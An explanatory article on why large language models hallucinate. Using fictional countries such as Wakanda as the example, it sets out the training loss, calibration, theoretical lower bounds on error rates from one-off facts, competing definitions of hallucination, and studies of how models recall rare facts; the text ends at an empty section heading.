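# Why large language models hallucinate, with fictional places as the example

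## What a language model does when it answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine such a model with other software, and they answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, some of which is false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for more context. Researchers call such answers hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the system presents as fact but that are false or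 invented.

People tend to attribute hallucination to the training task (predicting text is different from telling the truth), overfitting (the model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones), or questions about things that the training data cover barely or not at all. These explanations overlap, and people can easily misunderstand each other when arguing about them.

A fictional country is a useful test case. Wakanda is an African kingdom in Marvel's comics and films, rich in an imaginary metal called vibranium. Suppose a model tells a pupil doing geography homework about Wakanda's mining industry and never mentions that the country does not exist. To explain what went wrong, we need to know what the model computes and what a correct answer would have been.

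### Tokens and the loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as something like D/EEP/SEE/K. The individual letters are not directly there to count. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 every time. (DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and gets 1.)

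Given the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, on real text, the token that actually comes next gets a high probability. This is next-token prediction, and the quantity that training tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Adam Kalai gave at MIT, write it out token by token. For a text x₁x₂…xₙ and a model p, the loss is

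−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

and training aims to lower the average of this sum over the whole collection of texts. Dividing by n gives the average loss per token. Minus the logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the loss punishes a model heavily for ruling out something that then occurs.

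Take the three-word text "Zambia mines copper", pretend that each word is one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zambia | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| mines | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| copper | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The three losses add up to 8.29, and their average is 2.76. If further training raises the probability of "copper" to 0.90, the loss in that row falls to 0.11 and the average to 2.57. Multiplying the three original probabilities gives 0.00025, the model's probability for the whole text, and minus the log of that product is also 8.29. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the training text.

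The sentence "Wakanda mines vibranium" comes from a comic. If the model gives its three tokens the same probabilities as before, the loss is again 2.76, because no term in the formula depends on whether the place exists. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that no statement in the training text carries a true/false label, and that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. Training therefore aims to make text probable whether it is a line from a novel, a correct line from an atlas or a misprint in the atlas.

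A model can still learn to distinguish fiction from fact, to the extent that the distinction helps it predict text. Encyclopedias contain sentences like "Wakanda is a fictional country", and predicting them well lowers the loss too. A model also predicts better if its internal state reflects the kind of document it is processing, since "vibranium" is much more likely to follow "mines" on a fan site than in a trade report. Whether the learned distinction then affects the answer to a plain question about Wakanda has to be tested.

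### From predictor to assistant

To get an answer from a model, a program runs it on the prompt, picks one token according to the probabilities, adds that token to the text, and runs the model again. Picking the token is called sampling. Developers can have the program always take the most probable token, or use a setting called temperature to flatten or sharpen the distribution before each draw. If the choice is at all random, the same question can produce different answers.

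Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01" (3 July, 15 June and 1 January). The real date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability over many dates. But sampling produces a single date, stated without qualification, so a user who gets "15-06" can't see how little probability the model gave it.

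Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a very large body of text and produces a base model. According to Horokh and Rizzo, applying this predictor repeatedly is enough to make a crude chatbot. But a base model continues documents, and a plausible continuation of a question may be an answer or, as on an exam paper, four more questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It typically includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples such as good dialogues, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more probable.

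Post-training is partly meant to reduce confident falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues make an exception for cases where the user has asked for fiction. Post-training is also meant to get the model to abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer, such as by writing "I don't know". For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI therefore distinguishes accurate answers, errors and abstentions. The distinction matters because a model can make fewer errors by abstaining more, without learning any new facts.

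A model needs some measure of its uncertainty to abstain at the right moments. That measure is calibrated if the probabilities the model assigns match how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. With no information about someone's birthday, a model could give each of 365 dates the same probability and be perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from it would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

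Base models tend to be well calibrated, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its success rate well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues also use calibration as a premise in a proof that pretraining produces errors even from error-free text.

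### False about what?

OpenAI's short definition of a hallucination is a "plausible but false" statement. Surveys of the field often use broader definitions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes fluent content that external evidence fails to support, and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes content that a model fabricates without a "reliable grounding basis". Grounding means tying a statement to a source or an observation that someone can check it against.

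An answer can be ungrounded without being false, as when a model guesses a birthday correctly. It can also be false even though it is grounded in a source. In December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison reproduced a case in which a Google search for "encanto 2" returned an AI summary of a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot, directors and a release date. The summary linked to its source, a wiki where fans post ideas for sequels. When readers objected that the model had only summarised what the search system gave it, Willison agreed that this was not a classic hallucination and reclassified it as a fault of the whole search product, which still produced untrue statements about the world.

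A statement can also fail by contradicting the prompt. This was the original meaning of "hallucination" in the field. Machine translation researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and summarisation researchers then adopted it for summaries that the document did not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and gives the example of a news article in which a company misses analysts' expectations and a summary in which it exceeds them. A reader can find that mistake using only the article, but needs outside knowledge to see the mistake in calling Jeddah the capital of Saudi Arabia, an example from Alansari and Luqman.

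Researchers use the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly this contrast, but they define "extrinsic" in different ways. In the older usage, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use the term for a statement that contradicts the training data or external reality.

Liu and colleagues think the competing definitions differ mainly in what they assume to be true. In their opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text the model was given, while one who studies factual questions might call it correct.

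They propose stating three choices before judging whether an output is a hallucination. The first is a reference world, which fixes what is true for the task. The second is a "view", the part of that world the model gets to read. The third is a conflict policy, which sets which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The reply about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the passage about Baker Street takes precedence over outside knowledge, but not if the real world does.

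This works well for Holmes but less well for another of their examples, which is close to the Wakanda case. In this constructed example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves an encyclopedia article, according to which Freedonia is a fictional country from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in Freedonia. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location as false but the population as unknown. Read literally, their definition would not count an answer containing only a made-up population figure as a hallucination, which seems too lenient. One could fix this by stipulating that the reference world is complete, so that whatever the film does not establish is false. It is simpler to count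 invented claims alongside false ones, which is why the words "or invented" belong in the definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether guessing counts as hallucination. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. They want to treat it as a different fault when a model has some internal signal of uncertainty but answers confidently because its training favoured confident answers. Kalai and colleagues treat that kind of guess as the central case of hallucination. Liu and colleagues' formal definition can't separate the two faults because it covers only the claims in the output, and a user who reads a false sentence can't separate them either. The 2026 paper by Kalai's group avoids such "definitional tangles" by working with an abstract set of errors. That is enough for a theorem, but someone grading an actual transcript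 still has to pick a reference world.

Some writers object to the word "hallucination". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a human hallucination is a lapse in senses that normally track the world, whereas ChatGPT only produces humanlike text. They prefer "bullshit", the speech of someone who doesn't care whether it is true. This describes the pretraining loss well but fits post-training less well, since developers do try to reward accuracy there. Others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. Lamba and colleagues treat the parallel with human memory as only an analogy, while *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word more narrowly for arbitrary answers that conflict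 with each other when the question is repeated, as with Kalai's three birthdays. Mike Caulfield, a writer on digital literacy quoted by Willison (2025) in *Is the LLM response wrong*, thinks "hallucination" once meant something strange and specific, claims made up out of nothing, and became nearly worthless when people started to apply it to any error, including an accurate summary of a bad web page.

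### Three ways to be wrong about Wakanda

If a user asks who rules Wakanda and the model answers T'Challa, the Black Panther, the answer is correct because it is true in the reference world, the Marvel stories. People often talk about fiction this way without a disclaimer. A model that writes a new Wakanda story on request isn't hallucinating, however much it makes up, because nobody is presenting the story as fact.

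One real error is to present fiction as fact. For example, a model might include Wakanda in a list of African mining economies. Everything it writes about vibranium may match the comics, so the material has a good source, much like the summary of *Encanto 2*, but the model treats a fictional country as real. Caulfield would probably not call this a hallucination, but it is one by the definition above, because the statement is plausible, false and offered as fact.

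A model can also invent details that the fiction does not contain. Suppose it correctly says that Wakanda is a fictional country, then adds that in the comics the kingdom signed a fishing treaty with Portugal in 1974. The treaty is still a hallucination, even though the model said that Wakanda is fictional. This error is hard to catch because Marvel's writers have been adding to Wakanda since 1966, and a checker would have to search decades of comics to be confident that no such treaty appears.

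The error may also start with the user, who asks what visa a British tourist needs for Wakanda. The question presupposes that Wakanda is a real country, and a model that replies "a 30-day visa, available on arrival" has accepted a false premise. In an example with the same structure, which Alansari and Luqman classify as fabrication, a model is asked who first travelled to Mars and answers "Sarah Collins in 2022". The model should correct the premise in such cases. Abstaining with "I don't know" would leave the user believing that the visa exists and that somebody else could describe it.

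A single answer can contain all of these errors, and the visa answer contains nearly all of them. Distinguishing them is useful because the usual explanations of hallucination fit some better than others. Sparse training data could easily explain the fishing treaty error, but it is a poor explanation for a model treating Wakanda as a real country, since so much has been written about Wakanda.

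## Why fitting a model to text produces false statements

Even a model trained only on true sentences can produce false ones, and pretraining pushes it toward doing so. Kalai and Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for a simple setting with no prompts and at most one fact per document. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and to answers like "I don't know", and Nature published a revised version in 2026.

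The result isn't obvious, because some models never make false statements. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that recites a random document from an error-free collection, but both are very poor models of text. A model that matched the source of the text exactly would also make no errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. So the proof has to show that a model that fits text well after seeing only a finite sample must err at some minimum rate.

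The proof compares generating valid statements with classifying statements as valid or false. Classifying looks easier, since a generator in effect has to classify every statement it might produce. If it is impossible to classify statements about some kind of fact correctly, a model will also make errors when it generates them.

### From generator to classifier

A finite set of plausible texts consists of V, the valid texts, and E, the errors. For birthdays, V contains "I don't know" and the sentence giving each person's true date, and E contains the 364 sentences per person that give a wrong one. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives every error a probability of zero. The trained model has its own distribution p̂ over the same texts, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

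Now imagine a quiz. Half of the items are texts drawn from p, which are all valid, and half are drawn evenly from E. Kalai and colleagues use the language model itself to take this quiz. If p̂ gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text is marked "valid", and otherwise "error". Call the share of wrong marks err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then for any model at all,

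err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution p gives to the same texts.

A model can lose marks in the quiz by accepting a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts one only if its probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|. So every mark lost this way corresponds to at least twice as much error when the model generates text.

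A model can also lose marks by rejecting valid texts. If δ is zero, the model puts as much total probability below the threshold as p does, and all of p's probability there is on valid texts that the model rejects. The model can put at most |V|/|E| of its own probability on those texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest of its probability below the threshold must fall on errors. The factor of two appears again because only half of the quiz comes from p. If δ isn't zero, the lower bound on the model's error rate falls by at most δ.

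### Why the loss shrinks δ

Models that never err are consistent with the theorem because they have a large δ. But a miscalibrated model can lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues show how this applies to δ. They multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The slope of the loss with respect to s has a size of exactly δ at s = 1, so if δ isn't zero, changing s slightly in one direction or the other lowers the loss. Any family of models flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

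An example with invented numbers shows what the adjustment does to the truth of the output. Consider people whose birthdays the training data happen to omit. Suppose that in the wider body of text from which the data come, half of the statements about such a person's birthday give the date and half are "I don't know". Compare a cautious model, which abstains 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 365 dates, with one that abstains as often as the text does:

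| | Cautious model | Calibrated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of "I don't know" | 90% | 50% |
| δ | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lower bound on error from the theorem | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Actual error rate | 10.0% | 49.9% |
| Average loss on further text from the source | 4.15 | 3.64 |

The calibrated model has the lower loss but makes five times as many errors. It predicts text better because it gives dates as often as real texts about these people do, which is half the time. But it can't determine the correct dates, so it is a worse source of information.

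The example also shows why cleaning up the training data and adding plenty of abstentions isn't enough to prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues describe the opposite view as a natural conjecture that their analysis contradicts. A calibrated model reproduces the rate of abstentions in its training text, but that rate depends on what the writers knew, and they had information the model lacks.

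A small δ is a weak requirement, so the proof covers more models than it would under a stricter one.

### Estimating what the data leave out

To get a number from the theorem, we need the model's error rate on the quiz. For facts with no pattern behind them, that rate depends on how often quiz questions are about something that never appeared in training. Statisticians call this the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn from a source is one that the sample doesn't contain. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample.

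Suppose a collection contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three obscure people. Three of the ten are about someone who appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 30% of further birthday statements will be about someone new. This works because, if you compare each statement with the other nine, three of the ten are about someone who appears in none of the others. The next statement should be about someone new roughly as often.

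This estimate is very rough with ten statements, but it quickly becomes precise as the sample grows. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, which holds for any distribution, an estimate from a million statements has a 99% probability of being within 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass.

### The bound for one-off facts

Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to "arbitrary facts", which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all posts about such facts occur only once in the training data, they estimate that a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the posts of this kind that it generates.

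The later version deals with questions. Each question has a set of possible answers, and one of them is correct, picked at random and independently of the other questions. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

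The proof rests mainly on the fact that the training program has no access to the answers to questions missing from its data, so those answers could be picked after training without changing the result. The trained model therefore can't do better than a coin toss, on average, when it marks answers to those questions as valid or not. This means that twice its error rate in the quiz is at least about as large as the missing mass, which sr estimates. The term 2/min|E_c| is the earlier |V|/|E|, with two valid responses per question (the right answer and "I don't know"). The term with N allows for chance variation in the sample.

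For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.0055. With a million examples, the third term is 117.9/1,000, or 0.118. If sr is 20%, the bound is then 7.7% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also give a matching upper bound. They describe a perfectly calibrated program whose error rate, with 99% probability, is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

| Training examples (N) | Calibrated models err at least | The constructed program errs at most |
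| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the lower bound on a base model's hallucination rate for birthdays approaches 19.5% minus δ as N grows. The popular version of the result rounds this to 20% and omits the condition that N is very large. When N is below about 330,000, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. N is the number of questions with their responses, not the number of tokens, so it could be fairly small for a narrow subject.

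The popular version is easy to misread in two other ways. The singleton rate is a share of all training examples, not of all people. In the collection of ten statements, three of the five people are one-offs, but sr is 30% because they account for only three of the ten statements. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model gets the one-off facts wrong. The program in the last column memorises every answer it has seen, including those it has seen once, and all its errors concern people who never came up. One-off facts matter because their number indicates how much is missing from the training data.

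The 2025 version also improved on the earlier result for the birthday example. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. This amount is negligible for sandwiches because the number of false combinations is enormous, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, which leaves nothing of the bound.

### Spelling, letter counting and invented references

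If a pattern separates valid texts from errors, a good model can learn it, and the bound becomes uninformative. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" breaks spelling rules that the training text illustrates millions of times, so a well-trained model gets nearly all the spelling questions in the quiz right. Base models also rarely get capital cities wrong. No rule makes Lusaka the capital of Zambia, but the training data repeat such facts so often that the singleton rate for capitals is zero.

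Models miscount letters, as in the DEEPSEEK example, for a different reason. A good rule exists, but a model that reads tokens has difficulty applying it. Kalai and colleagues handle such cases by asking how well the best possible model of a given type could do in the quiz. If even that model does badly, every model of that type must make errors when it writes. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose the model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model has to treat them identically and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has seen.

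Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't explain the best-known kind of hallucination at the time, which was citing books and articles that don't exist. Publications are rarely one-off facts, since their authors list them on web pages and CVs and other authors cite them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical necessity to hallucinate references, and suggest that limited model capacity may be to blame. That's a fair explanation, since a lower bound on errors from one source doesn't rule out errors from others. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would treat Wakanda as a real country.

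### How much the assumptions matter

The result assumes error-free training data. Real training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, and models repeat some of them, so one would expect error rates to be higher.

The assumption causes more trouble for fiction. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text has some chance of containing. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces something that isn't in Wikipedia. If the source includes Marvel comics, "Wakanda mines vibranium" is a fact. The newer version lets users of the theorem decide which texts are valid, but it still requires that no errors appear in the source. So they must either count sentences from comics as valid or leave them out of the source. The proof can cover a made-up fishing treaty,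 but it can't count a sentence from a comic as an error when a model copies it and presents it as geography.

The theorem assumes a finite set of texts largely for convenience. Kalai and colleagues show that it still holds if the set also includes gibberish. It does matter that errors far outnumber valid texts. For true/false questions, the ratio of valid texts to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 1, which makes the bound trivial, and they need a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

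The one-off-fact bound also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when there are many wordings, and they generally treat their simplifying assumptions as understating the problem. Kalai and Vempala were less sure of this in the earlier paper. They noted that real facts overlap (if Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria on Tuesday, she has eaten there at some point), that some people eat the same lunch every day, and that documents containing several facts might make models hallucinate less. Any of these could bring the true minimum hallucination rate below the theoretical one.

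Researchers can't simply read the singleton rate off a real training set. The Good-Turing estimate requires independent samples, but developers remove duplicates from their data, which by itself makes more facts look like they appear only once. Experiments on small models with controlled training data largely agree with the predicted relationship.

### Is next-token prediction to blame?

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that the word-by-word procedure is irrelevant. The reduction does not refer to tokens or their order, and, as in the Zambia example, the loss is the same whether a program computes it token by token or for the whole document at once. The same bound would apply to a model that wrote entire paragraphs in a single step, if it were fitted to the same text with the same loss. They add that people also speak one word at a time.

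Some people blame hallucination on next-token prediction, arguing that a model can start a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully. For example, once a model has written "The town of Velmora was founded in the year" about a fictional town, it needs a year, and real documents almost never continue by admitting that the writer doesn't know.

An ideal predictor wouldn't start a sentence that it couldn't finish truthfully. The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the documents that start with it, so if all the ways of finishing a sentence are together improbable, starting it is improbable too. Kalai and Vempala accept that actual networks may still write such openings, because their computation per token is limited. Similarly, writing a book usually takes many drafts, even though the finished text can be printed one word at a time. This may well cause false statements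 in practice, in addition to the statistical problem.

In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues shift the emphasis, writing that "next-word pretraining creates statistical pressure towards hallucination". Their theorem still holds for any model, however it was trained. Next-token prediction causes hallucination in the sense that it is the method developers use to fit models to text. Replacing it with another method of fitting the same text wouldn't help, but training the model to do something other than match the text might, and developers try to do this in post-training.

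### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint gives a simple counterexample, a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, so the theorem barely constrains it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

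Some researchers, including Xu and colleagues (2024), argue that hallucination can't be eliminated. They treat language models as computable functions and trace hallucination to the limits of what programs can compute. The classic example of such a limit is that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no to every such question will get some wrong. But a model that is allowed to abstain doesn't have to get any wrong, so the argument supports only the weaker claim that no model can answer everything correctly.

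Another line of theory examines how avoiding errors limits what a program can produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a program that receives valid strings one at a time from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings, with no feedback on its mistakes. Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4 and 8. The language might be the powers of two or all even numbers. A program that produces only powers of two makes no errors in either case, but it will never produce 6, even if 6 is valid. Producing 6 would cover more of the even numbers but risk an error.

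Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main result is that a program can eventually produce only valid new strings, even where it could never identify the language, but it may leave out part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) develop this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues summarise both papers as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database program is consistent with this, since it avoids errors by producing a very small range of output. The results are therefore compatible with the reply that a model can abstain, but they suggest that avoiding errors this way would sacrifice a lot of valid output.

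Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, make the trade-off less stark by letting the program keep making errors forever but limiting how often. They find that, for sufficiently large collections of possible languages, each increase in the permitted error rate lets the program handle collections it couldn't handle before. This is closer to the situation of a chatbot developer, who has to decide how many errors to tolerate in exchange for useful answers.

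Das and Srivastava argue that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating. In their account, hallucination depends on whether the model ever produces a statement that wasn't in its training data, which they call innovation. Suppose there are at most K facts, U is the set of statements the model hasn't seen, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Then each unseen statement is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If that ratio is one in a million, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. This holds whether the model spreads its guesses over many statements or puts them all on one.

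One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds gets weaker as the training set grows, until it no longer implies any hallucination. That left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The bounds in Das and Srivastava don't depend on the size of the training set, so more data won't help a model that keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

This extends the original framework more than it refutes it, and it keeps the weak assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can correctly produce a sum that nobody has ever written down. In their experiment, they trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each new output was a review. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the judges assessed whether the output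 made sense rather than whether it was true.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the reply that a model can just abstain. It assumes perfect data, optimal training, and a closed world in which any claim the model hasn't seen counts as false. The model only has to recognise the facts it was taught, but it has limited memory, and there are far more plausible claims than facts.

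In this setting, the memory needed per fact depends on how much the model's confidence scores differ between facts and non-facts. For a model that recognises every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts, the formula gives log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. A false acceptance rate of 1% takes 6.6 bits per fact, a rate of 0.1% takes 10, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3. As facts become vanishingly rare among plausible claims, no finite amount of memory per fact gets the rate to zero. If there are 364 wrong dates for every person, a 1% rate leaves three or four that the model accepts with as much confidence as the right one.

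Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimises the usual logarithmic loss by giving high confidence to every fact, and giving each non-fact either zero confidence or the same confidence as a fact. Forgetting some facts, or becoming less sure of everything, is not optimal. Filtering by confidence therefore cannot separate the remaining false claims from true ones, because both have the same confidence. Requiring more confidence before the model answers does reduce errors, but the model then also refuses questions that it could have answered correctly.

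Guo and Li's limit applies to facts stored in the model's parameters, which also have to hold grammar and everything else the model has learned. Facts in a database the model can consult don't take up space in the parameters, so Guo and Li expect looking things up to help.

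## What happens when a question goes beyond the training data

A question can go beyond the training data because the data don't contain the answer, as with a birthday that nobody put online. It can also do so because the answer is rare, such as a date that appears on a single archived web page, or because the data state the fact often but in a different form from the question. For example, fan sites often mention that the capital of Wakanda is Birnin Zana, but few texts start with Birnin Zana and then name the country. A model that can answer "What is the capital of Wakanda?" may therefore fail on "Which country has Birnin Zana as its capital?"

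The bound for one-off facts applies to answers that are absent from the data. It provides little information about how well models learn rare facts or facts in an unfamiliar form, and it doesn't explain why a model that lacks an answer invents one instead of abstaining.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents about a fact. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" These counts are noisy. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27%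 contained something relevant.

The relationship was still strong. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), got 25% of questions right when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% right when about 10,000 were. Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, because people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

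To test whether relevant documents make a model more accurate, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another from scratch without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because a model of this size had done badly on those even with the documents.

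*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views as an easier way to measure how often people discuss something. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Even these scores probably overstate what the models had learned, since some answers are easy to guess. Models often gave the most common answer of the right type, such as "red" for a colour, or guessed a nationality from a person's name.

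Both groups doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that matching people on rare questions would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. (Elsewhere in the paper they mention 10¹⁵.)

### Have larger models closed the gap?

Frontier models increasingly agree on the answers to common factual questions, as *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes, so people who build tests have to look for obscure facts. In the preprint *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) sorted 1,400 questions into seven levels of obscurity and tested 201 models. Among 93 open models of known size, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning. Li's explanation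 is that a model can't work out facts like the year a contest began, so it has to store them, which takes parameters.

The best models correctly answered only about 22–28% of the questions at the hardest level, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. But newer models can recall more obscure facts. For three years, Li and colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

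Refusals and wrong answers both score zero on Li's test, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, and Li attributes most of the drop to more frequent refusals.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing item. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction.

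By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered immediately. When the models could first produce intermediate reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. Rare facts were mainly a recall problem, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show:

| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
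| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, out of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either storage task, but it counts as recalled only if most of the model's answers to each of the four questions are correct. The passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

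Li's and Calderon's results seem to conflict because they test facts of different obscurity. Calderon's questions draw on Wikipedia, where even the least-viewed pages cover relatively prominent facts. Li's harder questions include naming the subfield and some of the work of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Larger models have therefore closed most of the storage gap for encyclopedic facts, but not for more obscure ones.

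Rare subjects also share names more often. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) test models by asking for long answers about rivers, natural disasters and car models. They point out that English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. A model asked about one of them could give accurate details about another.

### Known facts in reverse

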